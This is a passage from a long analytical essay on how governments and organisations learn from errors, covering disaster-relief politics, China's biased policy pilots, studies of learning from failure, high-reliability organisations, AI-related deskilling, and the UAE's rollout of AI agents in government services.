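Yet preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total. These figures are rough. The standard error implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single cycle, and the next project may return less than the average past one. But even the low end of the range exceeds the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

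As in the city without measles, people may not notice when prevention works. Families know the government helped them when they receive a relief cheque, but they may never think about the levee that kept their house from flooding. Living with disasters does not seem to change this, since people in hurricane zones and fire-prone areas are no more willing to pay for preparation than people who face little danger.

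Healy and Malhotra also found that relief won votes when it went to individuals, but not when it paid for collective needs such as clearing debris. This counts against another argument by Goldstein and Salib, that democratic leaders need so many supporters that public goods are the cheapest way to win them. In these elections, aid to individuals was a better way for presidents to win votes.

Legislators may share the blame for neglecting disaster preparedness if they misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by S. E. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators tend to think. This is compatible with Healy and Malhotra's result, since people can support flood control in principle and still not think of it when they vote.

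### Tracing the harm to its cause

Even voters who see that things are going badly may not know why. Popper thought governments often make the cause harder to find by changing too much at once. If a government reorganises schools, taxes and housing in the same year and children's test scores then fall, nobody can tell which reform to blame. He recommended piecemeal reform, in which a government makes limited changes, compares the results with what it expected, and watches for side effects. He opposed utopian planning, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint.

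China has followed part of this advice on a larger scale than almost any other country, though without the free elections and open criticism that Popper also wanted. A central ministry typically announces a new policy and has some provinces, cities or counties try it, often in several waves. The government then either extends the policy to the whole country or lets it lapse. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 official documents to identify 633 of these experiments between 1980 and 2020, on subjects ranging from carbon trading to farm insurance. About 54% led to national policies, so the government did not extend every policy it tried.

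However, the trials made the policies look better than they were. In more than 80% of the experiments, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out, although official guidance called for representative sites. Wang and Yang attribute almost half of this bias to political incentives. Local leaders with good prospects of promotion were more likely to take part, and patronage influenced which sites ministers chose. Local governments also spent about 5% more than usual on the policy area being tested during a trial. Places that adopted the policy later, when it became national, did not increase their spending in this way.

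Wang and Yang found that the central government did not fully allow for these advantages, and so credited policies with gains that came from luck or from local leaders' ambition. They looked at windfalls from land sales and at the arrival of more ambitious local leaders partway through a trial, both of which could improve the trial's results without making the policy any better. If a windfall doubled a test county's land revenue in a given year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. An increase of one standard deviation in the local leader's career incentives raised that likelihood by 7.1 percentage points.

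Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth was then 74% smaller outside the test sites than inside them. A policy on farm insurance or clean air might have aims other than growth. But places that resembled the test sites also gained more than places that did not, so the choice of sites tended to favour regions that were already rich.

One reform shows how much the choice of test sites can matter. Starting in the early 2000s, some provinces began to administer counties directly, bypassing the prefectures in between, which gave those counties more control over their finances. The early test counties were mostly rich, and later waves brought in many poorer ones. Wang and Yang found that the reform helped richer counties and hurt poorer ones, and that it would have had about zero net effect nationwide. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without making the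 reform national. The reform would probably have looked like a success if the government had judged it by the first two years alone.

Popper's advice to start small is therefore not enough. A small trial limits the damage, but it shows a policy's effect only if the places that try the policy are comparable with the places that don't. Choosing the places at random would make them comparable in most cases, and the government would learn more without running extra trials.

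### Admitting the mistake

Popper thought that a planner with great power would find it hard even to hear about mistakes. Rebuilding a society takes many years and upsets many people, so the planner has to ignore or silence some complaints to get anything finished. Doing so also silences people who have noticed a real fault in the plan.

Tocqueville feared that a majority could have the same effect without censoring anyone. He observed that Americans argued freely while the majority was undecided but fell silent once it had decided, because disagreeing had become too risky. Politicians and writers then flattered the public as courtiers flattered kings. A council in such a city might sincerely believe that everyone liked the new bus stop, because the people who disliked it would not say so.

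Where people can criticise the government safely, elections partly solve this problem, because the opposition will publicise mistakes that the government doesn't admit. It will also make false accusations, so voters still need some way of telling which accusations are true.

China's experiments had no opposition to do this, and the people involved had good reason to keep quiet. Wang and Yang found that local politicians who took part in successful experiments were substantially more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in failed ones were not. When a policy fails, the central government usually just stops extending it and rarely cancels the experiment openly. This removes the policy and spares the government some embarrassment, but provincial officials who never learn why it failed may try something very similar a few years later.

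### Reversing it

Goldstein and Salib's argument from error correction is mainly about reversal. In a democracy, the losers of an election accept the result because they expect other chances to win, so every policy is provisional. Democracies also have procedures for changing their own procedures, such as constitutional amendment and electoral reform, which people can use to fix a voting system that keeps bad governments in office.

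They expect this argument to grow stronger in the far future because societies will be able to develop in many more directions, and so will be less certain which policies are right. Bad policies could also last much longer, for example under a dictator whose life technology had greatly extended. By contrast, they expect the argument that voters pool their knowledge to weaken as technology makes individual predictions more accurate. Good AI forecasters would therefore take away one reason for holding elections, and the power to remove a government would become a more important reason.

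A democracy can lose its power to correct its mistakes. If every AI had a vote, anyone who could afford enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters and buy an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely follow their owners' orders, or capping the share of votes that AIs can cast. They would put many such rules in a constitution so that an ordinary majority could not change them. Tocqueville, who feared majorities with unlimited power, likewise valued institutions that slowed them down. A democracy may need a few rules that are hard to change in order to remain able to correct its other decisions.

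Advanced AI could also strengthen governments that hold no real elections. In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a podcast episode about the paper, Goldstein and Salib discuss how loyal AI officials and soldiers could let an autocrat rule without human supporters. Autocrats today can fall when their generals desert them, but an army of obedient machines might never desert.

Some philosophers want more protection against irreversible mistakes than ordinary politics provides. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would work out what is valuable before doing anything permanent, such as settling other star systems. The reference entry *long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to perhaps a million years.

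Goldstein and Salib suspect that such a period of reflection would be less free than it sounds. An economy that grows by 3% a year will be more than 360 times as large after 200 years, and that much growth brings radical change. Society could finish reflecting before the change arrived only if somebody prevented the growth. They ask whether this would mean banning space settlement and the development of AI. But if reflection just means public debate and gradual changes of mind, free societies have been doing it for centuries, and it is unclear what the proposal would add.

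Supporters have a partial answer. According to *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, they specifically want to postpone substantial space settlement and the technological enhancement of humans, which would still allow much other growth. In *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog notes that Ord did not intend the idea as a very precise proposal. A narrower pause would restrict people less, but someone would still have to stop every country and company from leaving early, perhaps for centuries. An authority strong enough to do that might be very hard to remove.

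AI might shorten the wait for errors to be corrected by doing millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour. If its conclusions appalled most people, a government could impose them or let the AI argue for them in public like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib regard only public argument as liberal, but they admit that it might persuade very few people. The same difficulty led Bentham's Bulldog to favour a handoff.

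In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) also proposes a less specific goal called viatopia. This is an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards a wonderful future without having decided what that future is. It would probably include material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe and better collective decisions. More formally, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future.

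Goldstein and Salib test this definition with an example. A small group of well-meaning people could seize power and end democracy, with a 20% chance of creating a society at the 50% mark and otherwise achieving nothing, which gives an expected value of 10%. Keeping democracy would certainly lead to a society worth 45%. Only the coup offers any chance of a formal viatopia, so Goldstein and Salib are unsure which plan follows from MacAskill's idea. Their objection works against someone who wants to maximise the chance of crossing the threshold, but not against someone who uses the threshold only to describe a promising society and still chooses the plan with the higher expected value.

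In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that Popper's kind of reform, which fixes problems one at a time, gives no guidance about which to tackle first when several huge ones arrive together. He adds that it may encourage people to take quick gains at the expense of the long run. American disaster policy is a small example of this danger. Relief deals with a visible problem and wins votes, so the government keeps paying for damage it could have prevented more cheaply.

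### Remembering the lesson

Tocqueville credited lawyers with helping to maintain American democracy. They follow precedent, so a court deciding a question has to consider what earlier courts decided. No comparable rule obliges city departments to act on what they learned from their last experiment.

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that uses behavioural science to improve public services, opened a North American office in 2015. It helped city departments rewrite letters and emails, such as those urging drivers to pay overdue fines, and tested the new versions on randomly chosen residents. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 73 of these trials in 30 US cities. Starting in March 2021, they asked the departments whether they had kept using the new messages.

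The cities adopted only 27% of the new messages, though they should have been easy to adopt. The messages were cheap, city staff had helped to write them, and the cities had settled any legal or political objections before the trials began. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

The trial results made surprisingly little difference to whether cities adopted the messages. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had shown a statistically clear benefit and 25% of the rest. About half of the 20 messages they adopted had not clearly worked. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but with so few trials this could be chance.

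By far the best predictor of whether a city kept a new message after the trial was whether it had already been sending one of that kind. Cities kept the new version in 14 of the 21 cases where the trial had changed an existing letter, but in only 6 of the 52 where it had introduced a new one. The difference was 55 percentage points. The academics and behavioural scientists surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues had predicted 11. A city that improves an existing letter can carry on sending it as usual, but somebody has to arrange for a new letter to go out again. When cities dropped a new letter, they generally sent nothing in its place.

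Forgetfulness does not seem to be the explanation. Years after the trials, several city staff said they remembered the results, and they were right in 14 of 15 cases. But an institution has not yet learned from a result that only individual staff remember. Adoption was 33% where the city's contact for the trial still worked there and 19% where that person had left, though this difference may also be due to chance.

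DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages. The employees said a key factor was whether their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful. If the cities had adopted every message that worked, the average improvement across all the trials would have been 2.7 percentage points, but they achieved only about 0.9 points.

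### Too few errors, or poor use of them

In these cases, governments failed mainly by making poor use of the errors and trials they already had. Natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year in the United States while voters were ignoring preparedness. China's central government had hundreds of trials, and American cities had the results of their own experiments. Voters would probably not have learned to value levees from more floods, and more trials in rich counties would have repeated the same bias.

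This weakens the argument that a government which made fewer mistakes would improve more slowly. If a city uses only a third of what it could learn from its trials, it could run half as many, use all the results, and still benefit more. Supporters of optimal-outcome governance can reasonably say that software would apply results better than a busy official. It could switch every resident to the more effective letter on the day the trial ended, and it would keep the result on record when somebody changed jobs. But if it had applied the results of China's experiments just as promptly, without correcting for the choice of sites, it would only have spread overrated policies faster.

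Too little experimentation can still do harm. The number of new experiments in China peaked at 76 in 2013 and had fallen by almost half by 2020. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) describe how central control tightened after 2013, leaving local governments less able to adapt policies to their own conditions. They estimate that the economic costs of this centralisation significantly outweighed its benefits. Local experimentation therefore seems to have been worthwhile even though the government often misread the results. Hayek would have expected this, because better analysis of old results can't reveal what people would have chosen if offered something new.

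## What people and organisations learn from failure

A rocket explosion is hard to ignore, so if organisations learn from any failures, they should learn from failed launches. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the companies and government agencies that launch spacecraft into orbit. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail in future than those with no failures on record, but organisations seemed to learn very little from their successes.

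The lessons of failure also seemed to last longer. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary in strategy+business, organisations still had 89% of the knowledge gained from a failure after a year, but only 34% of the knowledge gained from a success. If those rates held, half the knowledge would be gone about six years after a failure and about eight months after a success.

In 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA hardly investigated. A few months later, foam broke off during the launch of Columbia and damaged the shuttle so badly that all seven of its crew died. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. The Atlantis launch had already shown that foam could come loose, but NASA investigated the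 problem thoroughly only after people had died.

### Finding lessons in random data

Madsen and Desai's main result may come partly from their method. Like many researchers in this field, they estimated how the chance of failure changed with an organisation's running totals of successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this calculation can detect learning where there is none. It reports a simulation of 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. The calculation still indicated that past failures made new ones less likely.

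If attempts are grouped by the number of failures that came before them, each group is a run of successes followed by one failure. Within each group, the failure comes when the total of past successes is highest, so past successes appear to cause failure. The actual failure rate does not rise as successes accumulate, so the equation can fit both facts only if past failures appear to prevent new ones. Running totals also drift in a way that makes chance results pass the usual tests of statistical significance far too often.

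The same thing happened with real records of American liver transplants. At centres that started operating in 1989 or later, each past death within a day of surgery appeared, by the usual method, to lower a later patient's risk of such a death by 0.17 percentage points. When random outcomes replaced the real ones, the apparent reduction was 0.35 points.

A safer method is to check whether a death affects the results of the next few operations. Applied to more than 111,000 transplants, this method gave no direct evidence of learning. If anything, patients did worse when the previous patient at their centre had died within a day. Their risk of dying within a day rose from about 1.2% to 1.9%, though the 1.9% is an estimate and the true figure could be anywhere between 1% and 2.5%. One possible explanation is that a shared problem, such as a staff shortage, contributed to both deaths.

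This makes Madsen and Desai's launch study weaker evidence than it first appears, but does not refute it. Nobody reran their launch data for the paper, and other details of a study's method can reduce the bias. The safer method also detects only quick learning. An inquiry like the one into Columbia takes months, too long for its lessons to improve the next operation. Desai also says, in the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), that older airlines with more experience of failure have fewer accidents. That claim needs the same caution, because at least one prominent study of airline accidents used similar totals.

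Researchers who observe organisations tend to be more pessimistic about whether they learn from failure. The management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame, and they usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked what share people were blamed for, they said 70% to 90%. Employees who expect blame have good reason to keep quiet about failures. Tucker and Edmondson also studied hospital nurses, who constantly ran into faulty procedures, and concluded that the hospitals were not learning from these problems.

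### Other people's failures

Individuals and organisations may learn from failure in different ways. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years as they took up a new kind of heart bypass, performed on a beating heart instead of a stopped one. The study covered 6,516 operations and counted one as a failure if the patient died in hospital. It adjusted for patients' age and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and hospitals, and general improvements over time.

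Surgeons got worse after their own failures. When a surgeon had one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more past patient deaths, later results were 76% worse. A similar increase in past successes was associated with 46% better results. Failures by colleagues at the same hospital were associated with a 37.5% improvement in the surgeon's own results, while colleagues' successes had no detectable effect.

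KC and colleagues attribute this to how people explain events. A surgeon whose patient dies may blame the patient's poor health, and so see nothing to change. When a colleague's patient dies, the same surgeon is more likely to suspect a mistake and try to avoid it. Surgeons did seem to learn more from their own failures if they had seen many colleagues fail, or if they had had many successes themselves, perhaps because they then felt less threatened.

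The bias in the launch research cannot easily explain the finding about surgeons' own results, because that bias makes past failures look helpful and past successes look harmful. But the finding could have other explanations. For example, if a surgeon began to accept riskier patients in ways the records did not capture, deaths would cluster even if no one had learned the wrong lesson. The finding about colleagues' failures is less secure, since it passes only a lenient test of statistical significance.

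Journals have retracted several of Gino's other papers because of doubts about their data. However, Gino did not collect the data for the surgery paper, according to co-authors who reported to Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data for her joint papers.

If people learn well from others' failures, a society needs fewer failures, because one surgeon's mistake can teach everyone in the hospital. This would favour a government that collected and circulated reports of mistakes from every hospital. But a surgeon still has to make each mistake first, and may learn less from it than anyone else.

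### Why failure is hard to learn from

*Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five experiments, with 1,674 people, that tested whether people learn less from their failures than from their successes. In one version, participants saw two characters from an ancient script, guessed which one represented an animal, and were told whether they were right. Because there were only two options, either result revealed the correct answer. When later asked which character represented a non-living object, people who had guessed wrongly did worse than those who had guessed correctly. They also remembered fewer of their own answers. But participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, which suggests that wounded pride made them stop paying attention to their own failures.

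*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* offers a simpler explanation. Suppose half of the participants learn from either kind of feedback, and the other half ignore it and stick to their first guess. Someone in the second group who rightly guessed that the first character was the animal will correctly choose the second character as the object, while someone who guessed wrongly will get the second question wrong too. Scores will therefore be 100% after success and 50% after failure, even though people learned equally often from both. The commentary also reports an experiment in which the same gap appeared even though participants had received no feedback.

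In *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure"*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argued that consistency could explain the gap in some tasks but not in their original one, because people in that task had no reason to stick with a first guess after learning that it was wrong.

Other researchers have since reproduced the gap. Keith and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated by Loss-Framing and Corrective Feedback*, found it in two experiments with 520 people, though it shrank when the feedback stated the right answer. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six more experiments with 1,306 people, and the gap reappeared in the three that tested for it most directly. The effect is therefore reliable, but repeating much the same task cannot show whether people stop paying attention or just answer consistently.

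Failure can also be hard to use even when no one's pride is at stake. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) describes a game with three closed boxes. One contains a prize of 80 cents, another a prize of 20 cents, and the third a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, players can find out where either the small prize or the loss is. If they know where the loss is, they can avoid it and expect an average of 50 cents from the other two. If they know where the small prize is, they can take it or gamble on the other two, which are worth 30 cents on average. About a third of players still asked where the small prize was.

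Fishbach also compares failure with passive instruction and finds that people learn more from failure. People who try to answer a question before seeing the answer, even if they get it wrong, learn more than people who see the question and answer together. In one study, students who learned to work through their own errors did better in a state algebra exam than a comparison group.

This second comparison matters more for optimal-outcome governance. When an AI prevents someone's error by supplying the answer, that person receives instruction instead of failing or succeeding. Fishbach's evidence suggests that people would learn more if they tried first and the AI corrected them afterwards. But they could do this in exercises, since wrong guesses about hieroglyphs and algebra harm nobody.

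### Learning the wrong lesson

People can also learn too much from a failure. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this mistake in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A similar trap led the greedy city to abandon a good training programme.

Suppose a restaurant serves excellent and terrible meals equally often, and 100 people each try it once. About 50 have a terrible meal and never return. The other 50 come back, have meals of both kinds, and eventually realise that the restaurant is average. The first 50 still think it is terrible, so the town as a whole underrates it, even though everyone has judged it fairly on their own experience.

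*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) extends the theory to people who keep choosing an option, but less often, once they think it is worse. They collect less evidence about it, so they are slower to discover that they have underrated it.

Denrell and March show that this process works against new and risky options in particular, even if nobody dislikes risk. A hospital that drops a new operation after two early deaths may believe it has learned from failure when it has only had bad luck. It may then continue with an older operation that has a higher but familiar death rate.

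Slow or forgetful learners are less prone to the hot stove effect because they give an option more chances before rejecting it, but they also persist longer with options that really are bad. Software that adjusted immediately to every result and forgot nothing would be especially prone to the effect, unless its designers also made it explore.

The effect is weaker when people share results. The 50 unlucky diners could ask the 50 regulars about the restaurant, and a hospital could check how other hospitals' patients fared before it gave up the operation. But if every hospital stopped after the same early deaths, nobody would have later results to share.

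### Learning before the accident

People can learn about many dangers from near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the loss of foam from Atlantis. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each time it appears. An organisation that investigates the fault the first time it appears has a 99% chance of doing so before anyone is harmed. If it waits for a disaster, the fault will appear 100 times on average before anyone investigates.

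Near misses are hard to learn from because they often look like successes. In experiments by the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people rated the manager of a space mission about as highly when the mission escaped disaster by luck as when it went smoothly. People who mistake a near miss for a success may even become more confident, since they took a risk and nothing bad happened. The launch organisations in Madsen and Desai's study were also poor at learning from near misses and small failures, according to strategy+business.

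Some organisations have overcome this tendency. High-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres, run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. Schulman (2021) describes how they work backwards from accidents that must never happen. Staff first identify the errors that could lead to such an accident, then the conditions that make those errors more likely, known as precursors. These include faulty sensors and high pressures, but also noisy control rooms, overloaded operators and departments that have stopped trusting each other.

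Staff try to avoid conditions that can lead to failure, even when no error has yet occurred. Pilots may refuse to fly in weather they consider hazardous, and operators may shut down a reactor because they don't fully understand its condition. An air traffic controller who says "I find myself in unstudied conditions" can get a section of airspace closed. Many of these decisions will prove unnecessary, but their organisations would rather be too cautious than overconfident.

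Delaying a flight is still an error in the comparative sense if the flight would have been safe. A high-reliability organisation therefore accepts many small errors, in the form of delays and lost output, to avoid one very large error. An automated system could do the same if its designers let it stop whenever it reached conditions it had not encountered before.

Schulman argues that major accidents rarely come from unknowable dangers. Before the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, somebody knew the relevant facts or could have worked them out, but the people in charge did not hear or did not listen. Staff in high-reliability organisations therefore keep asking what they have assumed and what they have left out. A maintenance manager at one nuclear plant told supervisors not to let their crews believe that managers had thought of everything.

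Drills also let people learn from failure without a real accident. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, where they can crash repeatedly and study each mistake. But a drill can only cover failures its designers have thought of, and people may behave differently when they know nobody can die.

These methods also depend on what people learned from earlier accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry built a strong system for reporting near misses. Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, report that the industry also reduced its operators' freedom to act on their own judgement. Safety improved, and plants made more money because they had fewer shutdowns. The industry accepted the changes because it dreaded another accident. Defenders of error could fairly say that a society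 that had never had such an accident might not have taken near misses so seriously.

Schulman warns against copying high-reliability organisations everywhere. These organisations run mature technology that engineers understand well, and their staff agree about which events they must prevent. Most public agencies have conflicting goals and less certain methods. Errors are fairly easy to define when the task is keeping two aircraft apart, but much harder when it is running a school or a mental hospital.

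Schulman's main example is the Covid-19 pandemic. Nobody knew at first how the virus spread or which treatments worked, and some deaths were unavoidable, so health officials could not agree on which outcome they had to prevent. In the United States, flu had killed between 12,000 and 61,000 people a year since 2010 without causing nearly as much dread as a nuclear accident. A government could investigate near misses on its railways and still have no comparable way to learn about its schools.

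### When a system is already very safe

René Amalberti, a French physician who studies safety, has argued that preventing small errors can eventually become dangerous. *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (Amalberti, 2001) concerns systems that have roughly one disaster in every ten million events. Operators use small errors to judge how close they are to losing control. If managers try to remove the last of these errors with more rules and more automation, the operators may lose this sense of their own limits, and the system may become too rigid to cope with surprises. (This differs from the claim that small failures, once suppressed, build up into a large one.)

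Very few activities are anywhere near this safe. Amalberti and colleagues compared several in 2005:

| Activity | Approximate risk of a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| Climbing more than three Himalayan peaks over 8,000 metres | more than 1 in 30 climbers |
| Surgery | 1 in 10,000 |
| Anaesthesia for healthy patients | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Civil aviation, nuclear power and European railways | less than 1 in 1,000,000 |

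They warn that these figures come from different kinds of records and are more reliable as a ranking than as exact rates. Even so, surgery would have to become about a thousand times safer before Amalberti's 2001 warning applied to it. The 2005 paper recommends that doctors give up some autonomy and become as interchangeable as airline pilots, whose passengers rarely know or care who is flying. Amalberti himself advises removing more errors at the level of safety most public services have reached.

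The argument about extremely safe systems is based on observing how people work in them, and no experiment has tested whether removing small errors causes disasters. Such a test would be very slow. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and a risk of one disaster per ten million flights would have a disaster about once every 20 years. If strict new rules doubled that risk, the airline would still have a 14% chance of going 20 years without a disaster, compared with 37% under the old rules, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the new rules hadn't raised the risk.

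There is better evidence that safety measures can have harmful side effects. Amalberti and colleagues describe restrictions on blood donation that reduced the risk of passing on HIV and hepatitis tenfold but greatly reduced the number of donors, so a patient who needs blood urgently after an accident may now have to wait. They also argue that people tolerate accidents less as a service gets safer. In France, the rate of patients' official complaints rose by nearly half between 1999 and 2004. When Florida made hospitals' internal safety records public, staff reported fewer incidents, so the hospitals lost information that could have prevented later ones.

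Aviation's safety record counts against a strong version of Amalberti's argument. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one in 2.7 million boardings in 1998–2007 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Flying became about five times safer after Amalberti's warning, while airlines continued to standardise and automate. This does not prove that every new rule helped, since better aircraft may have outweighed the harm from some bad rules. Airlines also kept collecting reports of small errors and rehearsing large ones, so their record is not the hardest test of the argument.

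### Keeping the skill to notice errors

Pilots still practise flying by hand, but many people who use AI have no comparable routine. If AI prevents their errors, they may lose, or never develop, the ability to notice the AI's errors.

The best-known experiment on learners is reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran it with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI. Students with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers did 127% better. All the students then took a test without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse, and those who had received hints scored about the same.

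Hints therefore seem to prevent the loss, but *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that no one has yet shown that such help leaves people better off than having no AI. The very large improvement during practice mostly disappeared once people no longer had the AI.

Later studies have found smaller losses of the same kind. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 585 people fraction problems and let a random subset use AI at first. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, people who had used AI solved 71% and the others 77%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students started using AI, their homework marks rose, but their closed-book exam marks fell and they later did worse in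 entrance exams. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so the students who adopted it may have differed in other ways.

People may learn less with AI partly because they make fewer errors themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. After 35 minutes, everybody took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors in code. On average, the AI did not make the programmers significantly faster.

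The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the task, compared with one for those with AI. Many of these errors concerned the new library, so the programmers had to understand how it worked to fix them. Shen and Tamkin think this helps to explain why they learned more. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI, so they may have learned more simply because they wrote more code.

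Scores also varied with how people used the AI. Aktagon's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that some groups with AI scored between 65% and 86%. They included programmers who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and others who let the AI write code but then questioned it until they understood the result. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix problems without finding out the cause did badly. The programmers chose their own approaches, so the more successful ones may have been better programmers or more interested in the library to begin with.

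*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked an AI for help did worse once the help was removed, but their later skill depended more on how much of their own reasoning they had done than on how often they had asked. When the experimenters made help cheaper to request, people requested more of it. An AI that is always available and free might therefore discourage practice even among people who would benefit from it.

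Not every study finds a loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also mentions a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's immediate results but had no detectable effect, good or bad, on their later skill. Researchers do not yet know how often AI will weaken people's skills in ordinary use.

It is less clear whether AI can erode a skill that somebody already has. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

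*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises serious objections from critics. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. If the doctors had lost skill, one would expect the number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths to fall significantly, but neither did. An earlier randomised trial of the same type of AI had found no improvement in detection, which makes it harder to believe that doctors had come to depend on it.

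Supporters of automated governance could also question whether the loss matters. Few people regret that calculators have weakened their long division, since they nearly always have a calculator available. If AI is always available and more reliable than the doctor, patients may be better off even if the doctor's own skill declines. This argument is weaker for people whose job is to check the AI. A programmer who can't debug code may approve a faulty program, and an official who has never assessed a benefit claim may not notice when software rejects the wrong people.

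However, people can keep practising without putting anyone at risk. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned from errors that appeared only on their own screens. Endoscopists could similarly search recorded examinations without AI, then compare their findings with those of the AI and other doctors. They would still miss some adenomas, but this would not affect any patient's treatment.

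## What automated public decisions do to the record of errors

Endoscopists can practise on recorded examinations because the recordings still contain whatever the AI missed. Officials who check automated government decisions need a similar record where they can find the software's errors, but some ways of automating decisions don't leave one.

Governments may soon depend on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions without a person directing each step. In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that AI agents would run half of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years. In the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he says that AI will "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time". The government will judge ministers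 partly by how quickly they adopt it.

In May the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. Individual emirates have gone further. WAM, the state news agency, reports in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) that Abu Dhabi's service platform, TAMM, has 3.8 million users, processes 95% of their requests with AI, and renews some licences before the holders ask. Dubai's electricity and water authority made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days.

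Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, said in October that the government was not considering agents for about 30% of its services because mistakes there would be too risky. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he calls any decision by an agent that affects a person's livelihood "a red line".

According to the trade publication PYMNTS, Virginia used AI agents to scan regulatory documents, cut permit processing times by nearly 80%, and found more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. These figures measure speed and cost, but it is harder to measure whether the right people got permits, and automation can make that even harder.

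### People who never appear in the results

A judge can later find out whether a defendant released before trial committed another crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone can find out if it was correct. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain the problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues described for machine learning in 2017. A closely related problem in medicine has an older name, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that if only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, estimates of how well doctors diagnose it can be wrong.

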